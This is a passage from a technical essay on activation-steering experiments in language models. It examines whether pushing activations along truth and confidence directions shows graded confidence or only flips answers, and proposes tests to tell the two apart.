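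(Δc⁺ − Δc⁻) − (Δr⁺ − Δr⁻)

The pushes were one and three times the standard deviation of each probe's scores. Subtracting the effect on random endings removes any general disturbance the push causes. The result was then divided by the standard deviation of the variation the statistical model left unexplained, and its sign was ignored.

| Direction | Smaller push | Larger push | Significant combinations, smaller to larger push |
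|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.068 | 0.155 | 7 to 24 of 48 |
| Support vector machine | 0.253 | 0.334 | 28 to 34 |
| Bürger and colleagues' truth direction, which allows for negation | 0.329 | 0.411 | 32 to 40 |
| Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own, trained on every word | 0.350 | 0.439 | 33 to 41 |

This measure is also abbreviated NIE, but it is a normalized interaction effect, so the 0.155 here and Marks and Tegmark's 0.85 are on different scales. The rankings can still be compared, and the mass-mean direction, usually the strongest in the earlier experiment, was the weakest here. The experiments differed in model, in where the push was applied and in output, so it is hard to say which difference explains the change in ranking.

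The normalized effect grew with the size of the push for all four directions, but this is weaker evidence of graded use than it appears. Suppose the smaller push produces an interaction of 0.6 and the unexplained variation among statements has a standard deviation of 1.5, so the normalized effect is 0.4. If the larger push tripled every change in log-probability, these would become 1.8 and 4.5, and the normalized effect would still be 0.4. A perfectly proportional response would therefore show no growth. The growth in the table means that the effect increased relative to the unexplained variation, not that it increased in proportion to the push.

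The experiment also uses an unfinished sentence. "The city of Riga is in" is neither true nor false, so shifting the position at that point can change which ending the model is more likely to produce, but not its confidence in a completed claim.

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied the push over a wider range. They trained a logistic regression on correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. They scaled the resulting direction to length 1, multiplied it by values from −5 to +5, and added it at every token of one layer while the model answered 617 new questions. In Qwen2-7B, the error rate fell steadily from 61% at −5 to 56% with no push and 52% at +5, a total drop of 9.1 percentage points. Random directions changed the error rate by 0.8 points, and directions at right angles to the trained one changed it by 0.3.

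Across six models, the difference ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points. The controls make it likely that the direction itself matters and that the effect doesn't come only from disturbing the model. But each answer is either right or wrong, so the error rate shows only how many answers changed. A fall of 9.1 points in 617 questions is a net change of about 56 answers. The curve could decline steadily even if each of those answers switched abruptly at its own push size.

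### Steering abstention and stated confidence

Two studies from 2026 steered confidence more directly, though along directions trained for that purpose rather than truth directions. In the abstention study described earlier, Kumaran and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 27B. They used the difference in average activations between 25 questions where the model strongly preferred answering to abstaining and 25 where it only slightly preferred answering. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the direction can't simply separate right answers from wrong ones.

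The researchers scaled this direction to 3% of the length of a typical activation, then added or subtracted 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 times the result while the model responded to 500 other questions. Without a push, the model abstained on 28.2% of them. The strongest push toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. These changes differ in percentage points (38.3 and 21.2) but are almost equal in log-odds (1.62 and 1.65), as one would expect if equal pushes shift a graded quantity by equal amounts.

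Pushing the model toward high confidence raised the share of questions it answered from 33.5% to 93%, but the accuracy of those answers fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

A high-confidence push could reduce abstention by raising the model's confidence in an answer, or by lowering the confidence it requires before answering. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67.1% of the effect to confidence and 26.2% to the requirement. The first figure is probably too high because they measured confidence as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of the option to abstain. The model always chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when this difference was negative. Because the difference determines whether the model abstains, it will seem to explain most of the effect. Asking the model to state its confidence separately after each push would have been a more independent check.

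In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) steered the confidence that the same model stated about its answers to trivia questions. They pushed activations by two amounts in each direction, on 200 questions where the model's average stated confidence was 0.55. Pushing the activation at the line break just after the answer raised or lowered this average, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Pushing at the last token before the model stated its confidence also shifted the average, most strongly in layers 30 to 35. The model therefore seems to assess its answer soon after giving it and to retrieve that assessment when asked.

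Steering had no effect at several other tokens, including the one right after the line break, although probes could decode confidence there too. At the token just before the answer, a probe explained about 20% of the variation in stated confidence, but steering there had no effect. So even where position correlates with confidence, the model may not use it, at least when it rates its own confidence.

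These experiments are good evidence that moving along some directions in a 27-billion-parameter model can both raise and lower its confidence, and by more than one amount. They don't show that moving along a truth direction does the same, especially since Miao and Ungar found that the directions for stated confidence and accuracy are nearly perpendicular.

### Why a smooth curve is not enough

Averaging over statements can make abrupt changes look gradual, as it can with added evidence. Imagine two models whose false statements average −2 on the truth direction. In the verdict model, their positions form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the model answers "TRUE" with certainty above zero and "FALSE" with certainty below it. In the graded model, every false statement is at exactly −2, and the log-odds of "TRUE" are 1.7 times the statement's position.

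| Size of push | Average probability of "TRUE", verdict model | Average probability of "TRUE", graded model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 3% |
| 1 | 16% | 15% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 84% | 85% |
| 4 | 98% | 97% |

No realistic experiment could tell these averages apart. The difference would be easy to see in individual statements, because in the verdict model each statement goes straight from 0% to 100%. The abstention rates of Gemma 3 27B, including their symmetry in log-odds, are ambiguous in the same way, because each question was either answered or not at each push size.

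Curves for individual statements can be smooth for another reason. A language model turns its final scores into probabilities with the softmax, which reduces to the logistic function when only two answers matter. A threshold followed by a softmax gives intermediate probabilities to anything near the threshold. The steps of a transformer are also continuous, so a small enough change in position always produces a small change in output. Steering can place a statement halfway along the line and produce an intermediate answer, even if no statement occupies that position without steering.

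The width of the transition is more informative than its smoothness. In the earlier example, where log-odds rise from −3 to +3 across the gap between false and true statements, the probability rises from 10% to 90% over about 73% of the gap. If the response were ten times steeper, the same rise would take up about 7% of the gap, and the model would in effect be applying a threshold. An experiment with only two or three push sizes could easily miss a transition that narrow.

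*From Directions to Cones* comes close to including the dose-response test in its definition of a truth direction. It requires the share of answers that flip to rise steadily with the size of the push. But this is again a count of flips, so a direction that encodes only whether a statement is true or false, without graded confidence, could meet the requirement.

### Pushes beyond the natural range

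The prediction that half a push should have half the effect applies only within the range of positions that statements normally occupy. A push beyond that range produces activations unlike any that text produces, so the model's response may be poor evidence of how it handles ordinary ones. The size of a push as a share of activation length isn't enough to tell whether it goes beyond the range. The strongest push in the abstention study was 6% of the length of an activation. If questions normally varied along that direction with a standard deviation of 1% of the length, that push would be a shift of six standard deviations.

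Pushes at several layers can also add up. Marks and Tegmark's push equals the natural gap between false and true statements, but they added it to every activation in the group at the end of the sentence, which covers several layers. Each layer passes on its input along with its own output, so five pushes in successive layers could move a statement by about five times that gap, unless the layers in between counteract them. Their "full-sized" push may therefore have moved statements considerably further than the natural gap.

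In the study of stated confidence, Kumaran and colleagues found that their interventions changed activations by no more than the natural differences between questions. The changes were about as large at the token after the line break, where they had no effect, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the effects elsewhere. However, a check on overall distance can miss an extreme position along one direction. If activations vary independently in 4,096 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in each, two activations are typically about 90 units apart. A push of 20 units along a single direction is small by comparison, but no natural activation would be that far out along it.

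Their swap experiment largely avoids this difficulty because the inserted activations were natural, although their new surroundings were not. They took the activation at the line break from a question on which the model was unsure and inserted it into a question on which it was sure, or the reverse. The model's stated confidence moved toward its confidence on the question the activation came from, while swaps between questions with similar confidence had less effect. The same method could test truth directions by replacing only one statement's position along the direction with another's, using source statements that cover the whole range of positions.

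### Changing the answer without changing the belief

When a push makes a model output "TRUE", it may have changed how the model represents the statement's truth, or only which word the model is more likely to output. Marks and Tegmark's design makes the second explanation somewhat less likely, because they derived their directions from plain statements with no request for a label and pushed activations at the end of the statement, before the model had to answer. However, their prompts contained two labeled examples, so the model could already have been computing its label by the full stop.

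*From Directions to Cones* describes training up to five directions, all at right angles to one another, to make a model answer "Yes" to false statements when added and "No" to true statements when removed. In Gemma-2-9B, random mixtures of all five changed 97.3% of the answers. Yet one had a cosine of only 0.23 with the mass-mean direction, and the other four were at right angles to the mass-mean direction. Many directions can evidently change a model's answer, and training a direction to do so doesn't ensure that the model normally uses it to represent truth.

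When the researchers stopped restricting the output to "Yes" and "No", the models occasionally replied "Sí" or "Nein". The directions therefore affect more than those two English words, but they could still encode a general tendency to agree or disagree.

Asking the question in reverse would help to separate a change in belief from a tendency to agree. If a push toward the true end makes the model more confident that Riga is in Estonia, it should raise the probability of "Yes" when the model is asked whether the statement is true, and lower it when the model is asked whether the statement is false. A tendency to agree would raise it in both cases. A more confident model should also be more likely to say that people in Riga speak Estonian, so testing what follows from the statement would be a further check. The nearest existing evidence of this kind comes from Schouten and colleagues, who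 found that shifting premises changed how the model evaluated the hypotheses that followed.

A full test would push individual statements along the direction in small steps at one layer, staying between the positions of known false and known true statements, and record the log-odds of the model's answer to both forms of the question. It should also compare pushed statements with unpushed ones. If the model uses position as its measure of confidence, a statement pushed from −1 to +0.5 should receive about the same probability of being true as an unpushed statement at +0.5. If the pushed statement gets an intermediate probability while unpushed statements at the same position get probabilities near 0 or 1, the model's confidence in unpushed statements must depend on something other than position.
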